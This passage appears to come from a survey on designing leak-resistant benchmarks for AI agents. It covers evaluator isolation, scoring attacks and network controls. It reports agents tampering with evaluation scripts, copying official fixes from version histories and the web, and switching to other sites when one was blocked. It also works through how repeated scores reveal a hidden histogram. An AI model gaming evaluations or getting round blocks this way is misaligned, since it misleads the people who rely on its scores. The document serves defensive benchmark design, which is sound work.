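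The design is more limited when the agent submits a patch, because the evaluator has to run the agent's code in the same place as the private tests. A badly built evaluator might accept a result that this code has influenced. In the star-counting task, the evaluator reads "139" as a number and subtracts, without running anything from the agent. Benchmarks that ask for a number, a ranking or a table can therefore have a cleaner separation than those that ask for a working program, provided that the evaluator treats the answer file strictly as data.

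Scoring the game-theory tasks in *MELD* requires running the submission, which is a strategy that plays against an opponent for 10 rounds in each of 10,000 simulations. Tang and colleagues therefore protect the opponent's and scorer's files and build a clean directory for every scoring. They also isolate the opponent's random choices from the submitted program, since a strategy that could predict those choices would win without being a good strategy.

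The evaluator also has to be available throughout these runs, because MELD's agents propose a batch of candidate programs, get a score for each, and use the scores to train the models that propose the next batch. Tang and colleagues run the evaluator outside the workspace, make the test labels and scoring files inaccessible to the agents, and restore both before each validation.

Restoration limits the damage if the access controls fail. Without it, one altered file could inflate every later score in the run. In MELD, the training would also reward whatever behaviour had altered the file. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files too. Restoring files does not keep them secret, however, and neither restoration nor access controls stop the scores from carrying information about the hidden labels.

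### Cleaning the files that the agent keeps

Moving the evaluator elsewhere does not help if the agent's own files contain the solution. Software repositories are especially likely to, because they record how the code changed. Xu and colleagues freeze each repository at a point where the fault is present and run it in an isolated container to confirm that they can reproduce the fault. They then remove several kinds of material from the agent's copy:

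- the version history, which can include the commit that fixed the fault
- the remotes, which are stored addresses of other copies of the repository
- changelogs from later releases, which may describe the fix in words
- build caches, where compiled files from a corrected version can survive
- any other files linked to the solution.

Removing the version history from the workspace is more reliable than forbidding the agent to look at it, and nobody then has to search the trace for banned commands, as *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* does. However, the agent also loses useful context, since developers often consult the history to learn why code was written a certain way.

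The problem description also needs cleaning, because public reports of software faults often include a discussion in which somebody works out the cause. Xu and colleagues replace this with a coarse description of the symptom, for example that two ways of computing a quantity disagree, and leave out where the fault is. They also reject candidate tasks with severe leakage. These measures affect only the agent's copy. The repositories are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to download the corrected code.

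Benchmarks without any software history can leak answers in similar ways. A data file may include a column that the original researchers computed during their analysis, or a spreadsheet may contain an earlier version. The builder of the star-counting task would have to check that the table of measurements doesn't include a flag marking the variable stars.

### What the agent still needs to know

A builder can also hide too much, so that an agent fails for reasons unrelated to its science. In the star-counting task, the agent needs to know that a dip counts only if it exceeds one per cent, that the answer should be a count rather than a percentage, and where to write it. The builder can tell it all of this without revealing the answer, 137.

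Units are easy to leave out. One task in the instrument benchmark is to find the distance between two magnetic sensors, and the expected answer along one axis is 315 ± 15 nanometres. An automatic evaluator that assumed nanometres would reject an answer of 0.315, although 0.315 micrometres is the same distance. Cai and colleagues use a language model as grader, which could recognise the conversion if the agent stated its unit. If answers are graded by a simple numerical comparison, the task instructions have to specify the unit.

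The output format can prevent other irrelevant failures. In *The AI Neuroscientist*, the agent has to mark which measurement channels on the scalp gave a usable signal. It saves the marks with each channel's name in a specified file format. The evaluator matches them by name, so a correct analysis isn't marked wrong for listing the channels in an unexpected order.

The agent should also know the metric, since different metrics reward different choices. One program that predicts house prices might have a smaller average error than another but a larger maximum error. The builder can publish the metric's formula because it doesn't contain the reference values. Conflicting instructions are as bad as missing ones. Collider-Bench's answer file describes its last bin in two ways, so two agents with identical simulations could submit different yields.

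Scientific background is harder to divide into what the agent needs and what would do part of the task for it. Xu and colleagues give every agent the definitions and constraints without which a task would have no clear answer. They treat explanations of the underlying science, excerpts from papers and suggested repair strategies as extra help. They ran agents with and without this help on 91 tasks where they could separate it from the rest. The help raised average scores and reduced the amount of text the agents processed and produced, but it did not reliably lead to more complete repairs. Poorly matched guidance could keep an agent focused on the wrong idea. This suggests that builders can often withhold explanations without making a task unfair, as long as they provide the definitions.

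Hidden tests may also require something the instructions never mentioned. A test writer who has studied the reference repair may unconsciously test for its particular details. Xu and colleagues therefore freeze the problem statement before the people writing the tests and the reference repair see each other's work. They also keep alternative valid repairs on the evaluator's side, presumably to check that the tests accept them. The public tests let the agent check that it has understood the request. The private tests use other data sizes, boundary values and input orders, so a repair that fits only the public cases fails.

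### An experiment with open and locked conditions

These designs rest mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) compares some of them directly in an experiment. Agents had to improve machine-learning programs that assess credit risk, classify small images, or judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The workspace included a training script and an evaluation script.

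Atinafu and Cohen measured evaluator tampering and test-data leakage separately. To detect tampering, they checked whether the evaluation file had changed and whether the reported score differed from a trusted one. Leakage occurs when the training code opens data or labels that it should not have until the test, and they detected it by logging which files the code opened.

They then ran the tasks under four conditions. In the open condition, the agent could edit the evaluator, and the agent's training code could read the test data. In the second, the harness ignored the agent's version of the evaluator and computed the score with a clean copy from outside the workspace. In the third, the harness blocked the training code from reading the test data but left the evaluator editable. The fourth condition combined both protections.

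Scripted attackers tried both forms of cheating every time, which showed what each lock could stop. Agents driven by language models were told to improve the score, with no suggestion that they should cheat. The tests used two versions of these agents and two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. The percentages were the same for both models.

| Condition | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents compromised the score |
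|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results cover 120 runs for each model under each condition. They show that neither lock can replace the other. For example, a clean evaluator will correctly compute the score of a program that trained on the test labels, but that score will be misleading. Otherwise, the results mainly confirm that the locks work as intended.

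The ordinary agents are more informative about behaviour. They edited the evaluator in half of their runs, and the log recorded no attempt to read test data. Where the edits could take effect, reported scores tended to be higher than the true ones. Locking the evaluator removed this effect, but that follows from the design, because the harness takes the score from its own copy and an agent can edit only the other one.

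The 50 per cent figure should not be read as a general rate of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen count any patch to the evaluation script as an attempt, even one made through confusion. The figure is also suspiciously round. It pools two versions of the agent, and would be exactly half if one version edited the evaluator in every run and the other never did. The language models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and a more capable agent might tamper less often or more skilfully. The absence of leakage is even weaker evidence, because the log covers file access within the main process and can miss reads by other programs that the process starts.

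Locking increases running time. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2 per cent to the median time. With the ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added roughly 25 to 31 per cent, while locking only the test data added a few per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to agents that triggered the trusted checks each time they evaluated their programs, which they did repeatedly. Locking would probably add much less time to a benchmark that grades one submission at the end, since its evaluator runs once.

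Weak separation is common in established benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws of eight types: poor isolation, answers within the agent's reach, evaluators that execute the agent's input, language-model judges open to manipulation, loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, reliance on output that the agent could have altered, and excessive permissions. Repairs tended to hold in benchmarks that had strong isolation from the start and to fail where the agent and the evaluator shared a process.

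### A check to run before release

A builder can find many of these flaws by looking at a task from the agent's position. This means starting the container exactly as a scored run would, and using the agent's account and tools rather than the builder's own. The builder then lists everything the agent can read:

- every file, including hidden folders, temporary files, caches and installed packages
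- every environment variable, meaning the named settings that the system passes to programs
- every service and tool the agent can call, with examples of what each returns
- every log, error message and piece of task metadata.

Xu and colleagues list similar places, stating that their private material is not available through the workspace, environment variables, logs or task metadata. For the star-counting task, the builder would search all of these places for 137, and for 0.0137 and 1.37 per cent, which express the same result as a share of the 10,000 stars. Putting a distinctive marker string in every private file makes the search easier, since the marker should never appear in any of these places. The search is worth repeating after a trial run, because harnesses often write logs and temporary files during a run.

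The builder should also list what the agent can change. A simple test is to submit a known wrong answer, alter the other files the agent can write to, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the evaluator depends on something in the workspace other than the submission.

None of this will reveal an evaluator that gives credit too easily. To find one, Wang and colleagues recommend in their checklist running a null agent, which does no work and returns empty responses, on every task, and they regard any score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation logic. This test would have caught the evaluator in Shao and colleagues' study that gave full marks to an empty submission.

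Scientific benchmarks need a slightly broader version of the test, because a score above zero can be legitimate and an empty response may be too easy to reject. One of the scores in *SWE-bench Science* is the average result over all private tests, some of which pass on the unmodified code. An agent that changes nothing therefore gets partial credit on this score, though not on the stricter one that requires every private test to pass. The remedy is to publish the null agent's result so that readers know the baseline.

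One task in *The AI Neuroscientist* uses a recording so poor that the correct answer is that no channel is usable. The specialist agent scored 0.90 on it by marking every channel as bad. An agent that wrote "false" for every channel without opening the recording would presumably have done about as well. Testing an empty submission would not reveal this, so the builder should also try submissions of all zeros, all "false", and the unchanged answer template. All three agents scored about 0.5 on the benchmark's anatomy task, and it is hard to tell how much skill that represents without a similar baseline.

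A null agent, which changes nothing, can test the detectors as well as the scores. Atinafu and Cohen ran one 120 times with each model in the open condition, and the reported and trusted scores still disagreed in 11 of the 240 runs. Their detectors flagged none of these runs because they required evidence of an edit or a forbidden read as well as a mismatch, whereas a rule that treated every mismatch as tampering would have flagged all 11.

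## What repeated scores reveal about hidden values

An evaluator can reveal the answer through the scores it returns, even if it runs on another machine and the agent can't reach any of its files. Suppose the star-counting evaluator reported how far off each submission was. An agent that submitted 139 and was off by 2 would know the answer was 137 or 141, and a second submission would show which. Pass-or-fail results also narrow the range. With a tolerance of 3, each failed count rules out seven values, so an agent that knew the answer lay between 100 and 180 would need at most 12 guesses to pass.

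### From scores back to a histogram

A histogram takes only a few more submissions. *Collider-Bench* scores its histograms by the relative $L^2$ distance, whose square is

$$d^2=\frac{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-y_j)^2}{S},\qquad S=\sum_j y_j^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the submitted value in bin $j$ and $y_j$ is the hidden one. Suppose an agent puts a number $c$ in bin $k$ and zero everywhere else. Each empty bin adds $y_j^2$ to the sum on top, and bin $k$ adds $(c-y_k)^2=y_k^2-2cy_k+c^2$. The total is $S-2cy_k+c^2$, so

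$$d^2=1-\frac{2c\,y_k}{S}+\frac{c^2}{S}.$$

The agent knows $c$, which it chose, and $d$, which the evaluator returned, so the two unknowns are $y_k$ and $S$. Two submissions that use different values of $c$ in the same bin give two equations, which determine both unknowns. Since $S$ is the same for every bin, each remaining bin needs only one submission. The agent can therefore recover a histogram with $K$ bins from $K+1$ exact scores.

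Take the reference values 4, 3, 2 and 1, for which $S=16+9+4+1=30$.

| Submission | $d^2$ | $d$ | What the agent can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 23/30 | 0.876 | One equation in $y_1$ and $S$ |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 18/30 | 0.775 | $y_1=4$ and $S=30$ |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 25/30 | 0.913 | $y_2=3$ |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 27/30 | 0.949 | $y_3=2$ |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 29/30 | 0.983 | $y_4=1$ |

The first score gives $(2y_1-1)/S=7/30$ and the second gives $(4y_1-4)/S=12/30$. Dividing one by the other eliminates $S$ and gives $y_1=4$, so $S=30$. All five submissions are very poor predictions, but a sixth submission based on their scores could be perfect.

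An agent that has done most of the work honestly needs even fewer scores. Suppose its simulation gives a histogram of 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5, which has the right shape but is 50 per cent too high. The distance is 0.5 for this histogram and 2.0 if the agent doubles every bin and submits again. From these two scores, the agent can calculate that it should multiply its original histogram by two thirds. Most models on the T5Wg task got the proportions roughly right but the total wrong, so they could have used two exact scores to correct their main error without finding its cause.

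Rounding the scores is a weak defence. If the evaluator rounded $d$ to two decimals, the five submissions in the table would give estimates 35 to 47 per cent too high. But larger values of $c$ change the distance more, so submitting 5 and 10 instead of 1 and 2 would bring every estimate within 3 per cent of the true value.

Collider-Bench returns no score during a run, so it doesn't have this weakness. Its builders had to withhold the scores as well as the files because five exact scores would have revealed the values in all four T5Wg bins.

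### Overfitting through honest attempts

Most agents that receive scores will probably use them as a developer would, to see whether a change helped. This can also spoil a test, though more slowly. Suppose an agent has to build a program that labels images, and the evaluator holds the correct labels for 4,000 test images. The score is the loss, here the share of test images that the program labels wrongly, and it should estimate how often the program would mislabel new images from the same source.

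The agent changes its program, checks the loss, and keeps the change if the loss falls. Some changes lower the loss because they improve the program, while others happen to suit these particular 4,000 images. The agent can't tell which is which and keeps both, so over many rounds the loss on the test images drifts below the loss on new ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, trace the problem to adaptivity, meaning that what gets tested next depends on earlier results. A holdout is a test set that the analyst keeps apart from the training data.

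Testing many programs does little harm by itself. If the agent wrote down $k$ programs in advance and tested each on $n$ images, a standard bound would apply:

$$\Pr(\text{any measured loss is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 4,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points for one program and only 3.2 points for 100 programs. This bound no longer applies once the agent uses earlier scores to choose each program.

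Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. In their worst case, a contestant submits random labels many times and combines the submissions that scored better than chance, which adds up their small agreements with the hidden labels. After $k$ submissions, the apparent advantage over guessing is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden labels used for scoring. They simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the returned score. The final submission scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

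Overfitting would take a different form in Collider-Bench, because its reference yields are not a sample from a larger population. An agent might loosen its photon selection until the total came out right. The four numbers would then be accurate for T5Wg, but the analysis would contain both the original mistake and a second one that cancels it, so it could fail on the next theory.

### A holdout that answers sparingly

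Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm, which they call Thresholdout. For an image-labelling program, a query works like this:

1. The algorithm computes the program's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for example one percentage point plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
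3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a program is right on 90 per cent of the training images and 89.5 per cent of the holdout, the analyst will usually get back 90, which she already knew, and learn only that her program has not overfitted. If the holdout accuracy is 82 per cent, she gets a figure near 82, and the answer uses up part of the budget. The noise in the threshold keeps her from working out the exact holdout accuracy by testing where the response switches from the training figure to the holdout figure.

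The proof uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no response depends much on any single record. A program can't adapt to the quirks of individual test images if the responses hardly reflect them. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no.

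These guarantees need a great deal of data. Suppose a builder wants to allow 100 queries, 10 of which may reveal overfitting, and wants every answer within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The explicit condition in Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 55 million test examples. The method may well work with far fewer, because the theorem covers any strategy and Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones. But a builder with a few thousand examples can't cite the theorem as proof that the test is safe.

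### The Ladder's update rule

Blum and Hardt addressed machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit labels repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle mainly limited how often teams could submit and, to some extent, how many digits of each score it showed. Blum and Hardt instead change the rule for when a team gets a new score.

Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the loss of submission $t$ on the test set, and $R_t$ the loss that the leaderboard shows afterwards. The Ladder starts with $R_0=\infty$ and applies

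$$R_t=\begin{cases}[R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $[x]_\eta$ means $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. A team sees a new number only when it beats its previous best by more than $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$:

| Submission | True loss on the test set | Loss shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
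| 2 | 0.295 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.27 |

The team can't tell that its second submission was slightly better than its first and its third slightly worse. Differences this small are often due to chance, and a team that saw them could overfit to them.

The proof counts how much the leaderboard can reveal. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the displayed loss can fall only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions a team makes. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the standard bound to cover every program that could appear in any of them. If $R_D(f_i)$ is the loss that submission $i$ would have on new data, then

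$$\Pr\left(\left|\min_{i\le t}R_D(f_i)-R_t\right|>\varepsilon+\eta\right)\le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log\tfrac{4t}{\eta}+1\right).$$

The first term in the exponent comes from the size of the test set and the second from the number of histories. A smaller step shows finer improvements but allows more histories. With the best choice of $\eta$, the error after $k$ submissions is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the teams choose all their submissions in advance.

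The Ladder's benefit appears only after many submissions. For 4,000 test examples and 100 submissions, ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's bound is 0.15 and the worst-case error with exact scores is 0.16. At 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's bound rises only to 0.16, while the worst-case error with exact scores rises to 0.5.

The Ladder achieves this partly by estimating only the best result so far, not every submission as Thresholdout does. That is enough for a leaderboard. The right step size is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data, by checking whether an improvement is large compared with the variation between individual examples. They reran a Kaggle competition with this version, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same ranking. But little overfitting had occurred in the original competition, so the rerun shows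 mainly that the Ladder does little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that honest use often causes little trouble because an analyst who only checks whether a new version clearly beats the old one is already following the Ladder's rule.

A team with several accounts gets a separate run of the Ladder algorithm for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel runs of an agent would count as separate accounts if they could share what they learned.

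Neither remedy suits a reference of four numbers. Both rely on the test set having too many examples for a few imprecise responses to describe, but a few responses can describe four bins quite well. Under the Ladder, an agent could still approach the hidden histogram in steps larger than $\eta$.

### Feedback on some cases, grades on others

Some recent benchmarks avoid the problem by giving agents full feedback on one set of cases and grading them on another. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3,000 tasks made from 500 existing programs, many of them scientific. The agent sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs, but not its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Each task has on average 5.2 public scenarios, or sets of inputs, and 2.8 hidden ones. The agent can test its program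 on the public scenarios and revise it. To pass, the program must match the original on every hidden scenario and clear checks against shortcuts.

The agent can't learn a hidden value from its scores, because it is scored only on the public scenarios, and it already has the expected outputs for those. The public examples could still reveal hidden values if the public and hidden scenarios overlapped. Li and colleagues made six tasks from each program, so they compared every pair of tasks and confirmed that no task's hidden scenarios appear in another's public or hidden set.

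Li and colleagues also tried three ways of answering the hidden scenarios with an output copied from the public ones. The copied outputs matched between 34 and 44 per cent of the hidden output fields but never passed a task. The failures were guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded any task on which copying worked. However, the partial matches show how much credit copying would earn under a more generous scoring rule.

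The hidden scenarios make a large difference to the results. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max passed 685 of the 3,000 tasks, with one attempt at each. It left a runnable program in 2,781 tasks, but 1,591 of those programs gave the same output on different hidden scenarios, and another 75 replayed a public output. In one task, which was to repair the mass and inertia fields in a robot description, its program passed all six public scenarios but failed a hidden one because it tried to convert an unfamiliar category into a whole number.

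Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pass is still limited evidence, because agreement on about three hidden scenarios doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. The verdicts can also carry information into later models. Li and colleagues trained another model on the runs that passed and tested it partly on 100 held-out tasks. They don't claim that the results carry over to unfamiliar programs, because tasks made from the same program could appear in both the training set and the held-out set.

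Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, apply the same idea to open-ended research. Their benchmark, Scientist World, turns machine-learning papers into tasks in which an agent tries to beat the paper's method. The agent develops its method against a visible evaluator, which it can run repeatedly but not alter, while the hidden evaluator and its data are absent from the workspace. When the agent declares that it has finished, the harness proceeds in stages:

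1. It checks that the agent has produced every required score on the visible data.
2. It makes the method read-only.
3. It copies in the hidden evaluator from an untouched original and runs it on the frozen method.
4. If that run fails, the agent gets five turns to repair things such as missing packages, with the method still frozen.
5. If the repairs don't work, the agent gets three more turns in which it can change the method, under stricter instructions about honesty. The harness marks these turns in the trace.

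The repair turns keep a good method from failing because of a missing package, but they can again let a little information about the hidden data reach the agent. An agent has to learn something about a failure to repair it, and an error message can describe hidden data. If the robot program had failed at this stage, the message might have named the unfamiliar category. The agent could do little with that information during the first five turns, when it can't change the method, but it could add the category during the last three. One could call this either fixing the interface or adapting to the test, but the marks in the trace at least let a reader count such runs separately.

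Lu and colleagues also report how well gains on the visible data carried over to the hidden data. The rank correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.57 when agents started from the paper's code and 0.69 when they started from scratch. A gain on the visible data became a loss on the hidden data in 8 per cent of runs that started from the paper's code and 5 per cent of those that started from scratch. They conclude that gains usually survive, and most attempts did beat the paper's method on the hidden data (84 and 74 per cent). But their overfitting figures count only reversals, so they would not include a method that gained ten points on the visible data and only one on the hidden data.

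The headline score weakens the protection further because it averages the visible and hidden results, so half of it comes from data the agent could tune against for the whole run. The hidden result alone would be a better basis for comparing agents, with the visible result reported beside it to show the gap between them.

### What an agent loses without feedback

Returning no scores is the safest option, but it changes which skill the test measures. Scientists rarely get an analysis right the first time, so they compare it with something known and look for the cause of any discrepancy. An agent on Collider-Bench has to rely on internal checks instead, such as whether the number of surviving events is plausible. That skill is useful because a truly new result has no reference value, but it differs from debugging against a known value. Some systems, such as MELD, can't work without scores.

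Some feedback reveals nothing about the reference. Collider-Bench accepts a submission only if the file is well formed and every bin holds a finite, non-negative number. A harness could run this check whenever the agent asked, because the result doesn't depend on the hidden yields. This could prevent some failures caused by an unfilled or broken answer file, which are a poor measure of an agent's physics ability.

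If a benchmark returns scores on the graded cases, its builders can at least limit how many scores an agent receives and publish how many it received next to its result. A distance of 0.13 on the first submission is much better evidence of skill than the same distance on the fiftieth.

A builder of particle physics tasks could also split the cases as Li and colleagues do, since two of Collider-Bench's tasks use the same CMS paper with different theories. The builder could give the agent the yields for one theory, T5Wg, let it compare and correct its work as often as it liked, and grade it only on the second theory. An agent that just rescaled its histogram to match T5Wg would gain little if its error was specific to that theory, such as a production rate for the wrong process. It would gain more if the same factor was wrong in both, so the builder would still need to look at the code. The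 yields for the second theory are also public, and an agent with access to them would not need any scores.

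## Answers that are on the internet: blocking, recording and forbidding

Even if builders hide their own copy of a reference value, they can't withdraw the paper it came from. But they can turn off the network, allow only certain sites, block certain sites, record the agent's requests, or tell the agent not to look for the answer.

| Option | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate work it prevents |
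|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Every lookup from inside the container | Search tools that run outside the container | Installing software, querying databases, reading the literature |
| List of allowed sites | Lookups anywhere else | Answers on an allowed site | Use of sources the builders didn't foresee |
| List of blocked sites | Lookups on the listed sites | Copies on other sites | Other uses of the blocked sites |
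| Proxy that records requests | Nothing by itself | Requests that take another path | None |
| Instruction alone | Lookups by agents that obey | Lookups by agents that don't | Anything a vague rule seems to forbid |

### Closing the network

Turning the network off blocks every site that has the answer. How much this hinders an agent depends on the task. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software, which a builder can do before the run. They also consulted documentation and, for code-breaking puzzles, a public database of factored numbers. Scientific agents are likely to need more, such as star catalogues, particle data and the papers that explain a method.

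A closed network usually still has a connection to the model provider's servers, because the model often runs there, and some providers offer search tools that run on their servers too. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) turned off the built-in web search of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and restricted its network access, but a second search tool stayed available through another server. The logs showed attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. The experimenters discarded all five blocks containing those runs, whether or not the search had worked, because they couldn't afford to repeat the whole experiment. Checking the container's own connection would not have revealed this gap, but a builder can look for it by trying to fetch a known web page with every tool the agent has.

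A test builder can give agents a local library to search instead of the live web. *FutureSim* (2026) tests how well agents forecast events while a simulation replays the news. The agents can connect to no outside addresses except the model providers'. They search a stored collection of articles that grows as the simulated date advances, and the search tool returns nothing from after that date.

For the star-counting task, the library could contain only papers older than the one with the answer. This would exclude that paper and everything that cites it, but also later corrections to the measurements. The builder would still have to check for an early draft or conference abstract that gives the count.

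### Lists of sites

A list of allowed sites works even if the builder doesn't know where the answer is, because it blocks every other site. But an allowed site may also contain the answer. CAISI once left internet access on during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. OpenAI's o3 installed a newer version of the library it was repairing and read the corrected code there. A list that allowed only software registries would not have prevented this unless it also restricted which versions the agent could download.

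This weakness is worse for science, because the databases an agent most needs often hold the results. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines agents that answer biomedical questions by searching. One of them, Valyu, searches a restricted collection rather than the general web. The study found no case in which Valyu had retrieved a leaked answer on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but it found severe contamination on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of biomedical papers. It concludes that the risk depends on how far the searchable collection overlaps with the benchmark's source material, so a specialised search tool does not in itself protect against contamination.

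The same problem arises in particle physics, where a single HEPData record can contain both the bin definitions that a *Collider-Bench* agent is allowed to look up and the yields that it is forbidden to see. A list of allowed or blocked sites cannot separate the two, so the builder would need a tool that returns the definitions and withholds the yields.

A list of blocked sites leaves the agent with most of the web, but the test's builder has to find every copy of the answer. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can build their own solutions to large batches of similar problems. Its blocklist covers pages that expose the test labels and pages that offer models trained on them, since an agent could use such a model to get the answers indirectly. The list might have gaps, so a language model also audited the data, reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs.

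Blocking one source of answers can lead agents to look for others. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how this happened at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over a weekend of training, one model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks taken from the history of real software projects, jumped to about 64 per cent. The model had found the official fixes in the version history that came with each task. When Poolside removed the later history, agents went to GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. When Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in software registries, though not always successfully.

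The agents had so many alternatives because public software exists in many copies. Blocking one site keeps the agent from using it but doesn't remove the agent's reason for searching. Published scientific results also exist in many copies, as Abram's examples of lecture slides and forum posts suggest. The account by Adams and colleagues is good evidence that agents can switch to other sites to retrieve answers, but it gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often they do.

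The GitHub block also interfered with legitimate work, because the harness needed GitHub to install software and run the scoring, and agents had good reasons to read the code of projects that theirs depended on. Adams and colleagues still found the block effective on the SWE-bench family, where the fixes come straight from GitHub. They rejected a full web block because some of their benchmarks need downloads and because they want to measure agents that can search as they would in ordinary use. They conclude that agents with network access will always be able to find a leaked solution.

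### Recording requests

A proxy is a server that passes the agent's requests on to the internet, and it can keep a log of them. Logging doesn't block requests, but it can reveal lookups that are hard to see in the trace. If an agent writes a long script and runs it, the trace may show only the command that started the script, while the proxy records each site the script contacted.

The log also has gaps. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy records which site the agent contacted but not which page it read. If the log lists a preprint server, the agent may have read about a method or opened the paper with the answer. A builder can configure the proxy to decrypt the traffic, but this takes more work and can break some software. The proxy also does not record searches that run on a model provider's servers, like those in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*.

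If the log shows only a few violations, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs by hand. If violations are common, it suggests adding a check to the scoring that marks those runs as failures. The two methods give different scores, because discarding a run removes it from the average while failing it lowers the average. The builder should therefore choose between them before seeing the results.

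### Cursor's comparison

In 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, measured how much difference an open network makes by running the same benchmarks under ordinary and strict conditions. Jain describes the comparison in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

A language model first audited 731 traces of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro under ordinary conditions. The auditing model saw the task and the trace but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 57 per cent of the traces the agent had found the official fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and that in 9 per cent it had found the fix in the version history. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark itself, with the hidden tests and the official solution. Among the successful runs, 63 per cent had retrieved the fix.

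Cursor then removed the version history until scoring and blocked network access except through a proxy that allowed only software registries. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related benchmark, and Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
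| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Open network access changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored almost 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 Max under ordinary conditions and more than 4 points lower under strict ones.

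Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It maintains its own benchmark, built from private code, and Jain recommends benchmarks of that kind. But Jain also reports that Cursor's own model had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro. The basic finding has some outside support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

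### Retrieval and inflation

When Cursor closed the main routes to the fixes, Opus 4.8 Max's score of 87.1 fell by only 14 points. If 63 per cent of its successes involved retrieval, those runs had contributed about 55 points, so the 63 per cent is not a measure of how much of the score was false.

If sealing changed nothing else, the runs that had not retrieved a fix would still contribute 32 points under strict conditions. The remaining 41 points of the strict score would then come from tasks on which the agent had previously retrieved the fix. Those tasks had contributed 55 points, so the agent could have solved about three quarters of them without looking anything up.

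This estimate doesn't depend much on the assumption. Some tasks that failed under ordinary conditions may have passed under strict ones by chance. The failures under ordinary conditions amount to 12.9 points. Even if all of them had become passes, at least 28 of the 55 points, just over half, would still have to come from the tasks with retrieved fixes.

Both figures assume that the auditor correctly identified which runs retrieved a fix, but Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. They also assume that no run retrieved a fix under strict conditions. Jain calls the proxy a "best-effort" control, and software registries can hold corrected code, so a few of the strict passes may also have been copied. But closing the network may have made some legitimate work harder, in which case 73.0 understates the agent's ability. An agent that solved a task without looking up the fix could also have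 remembered it from training.

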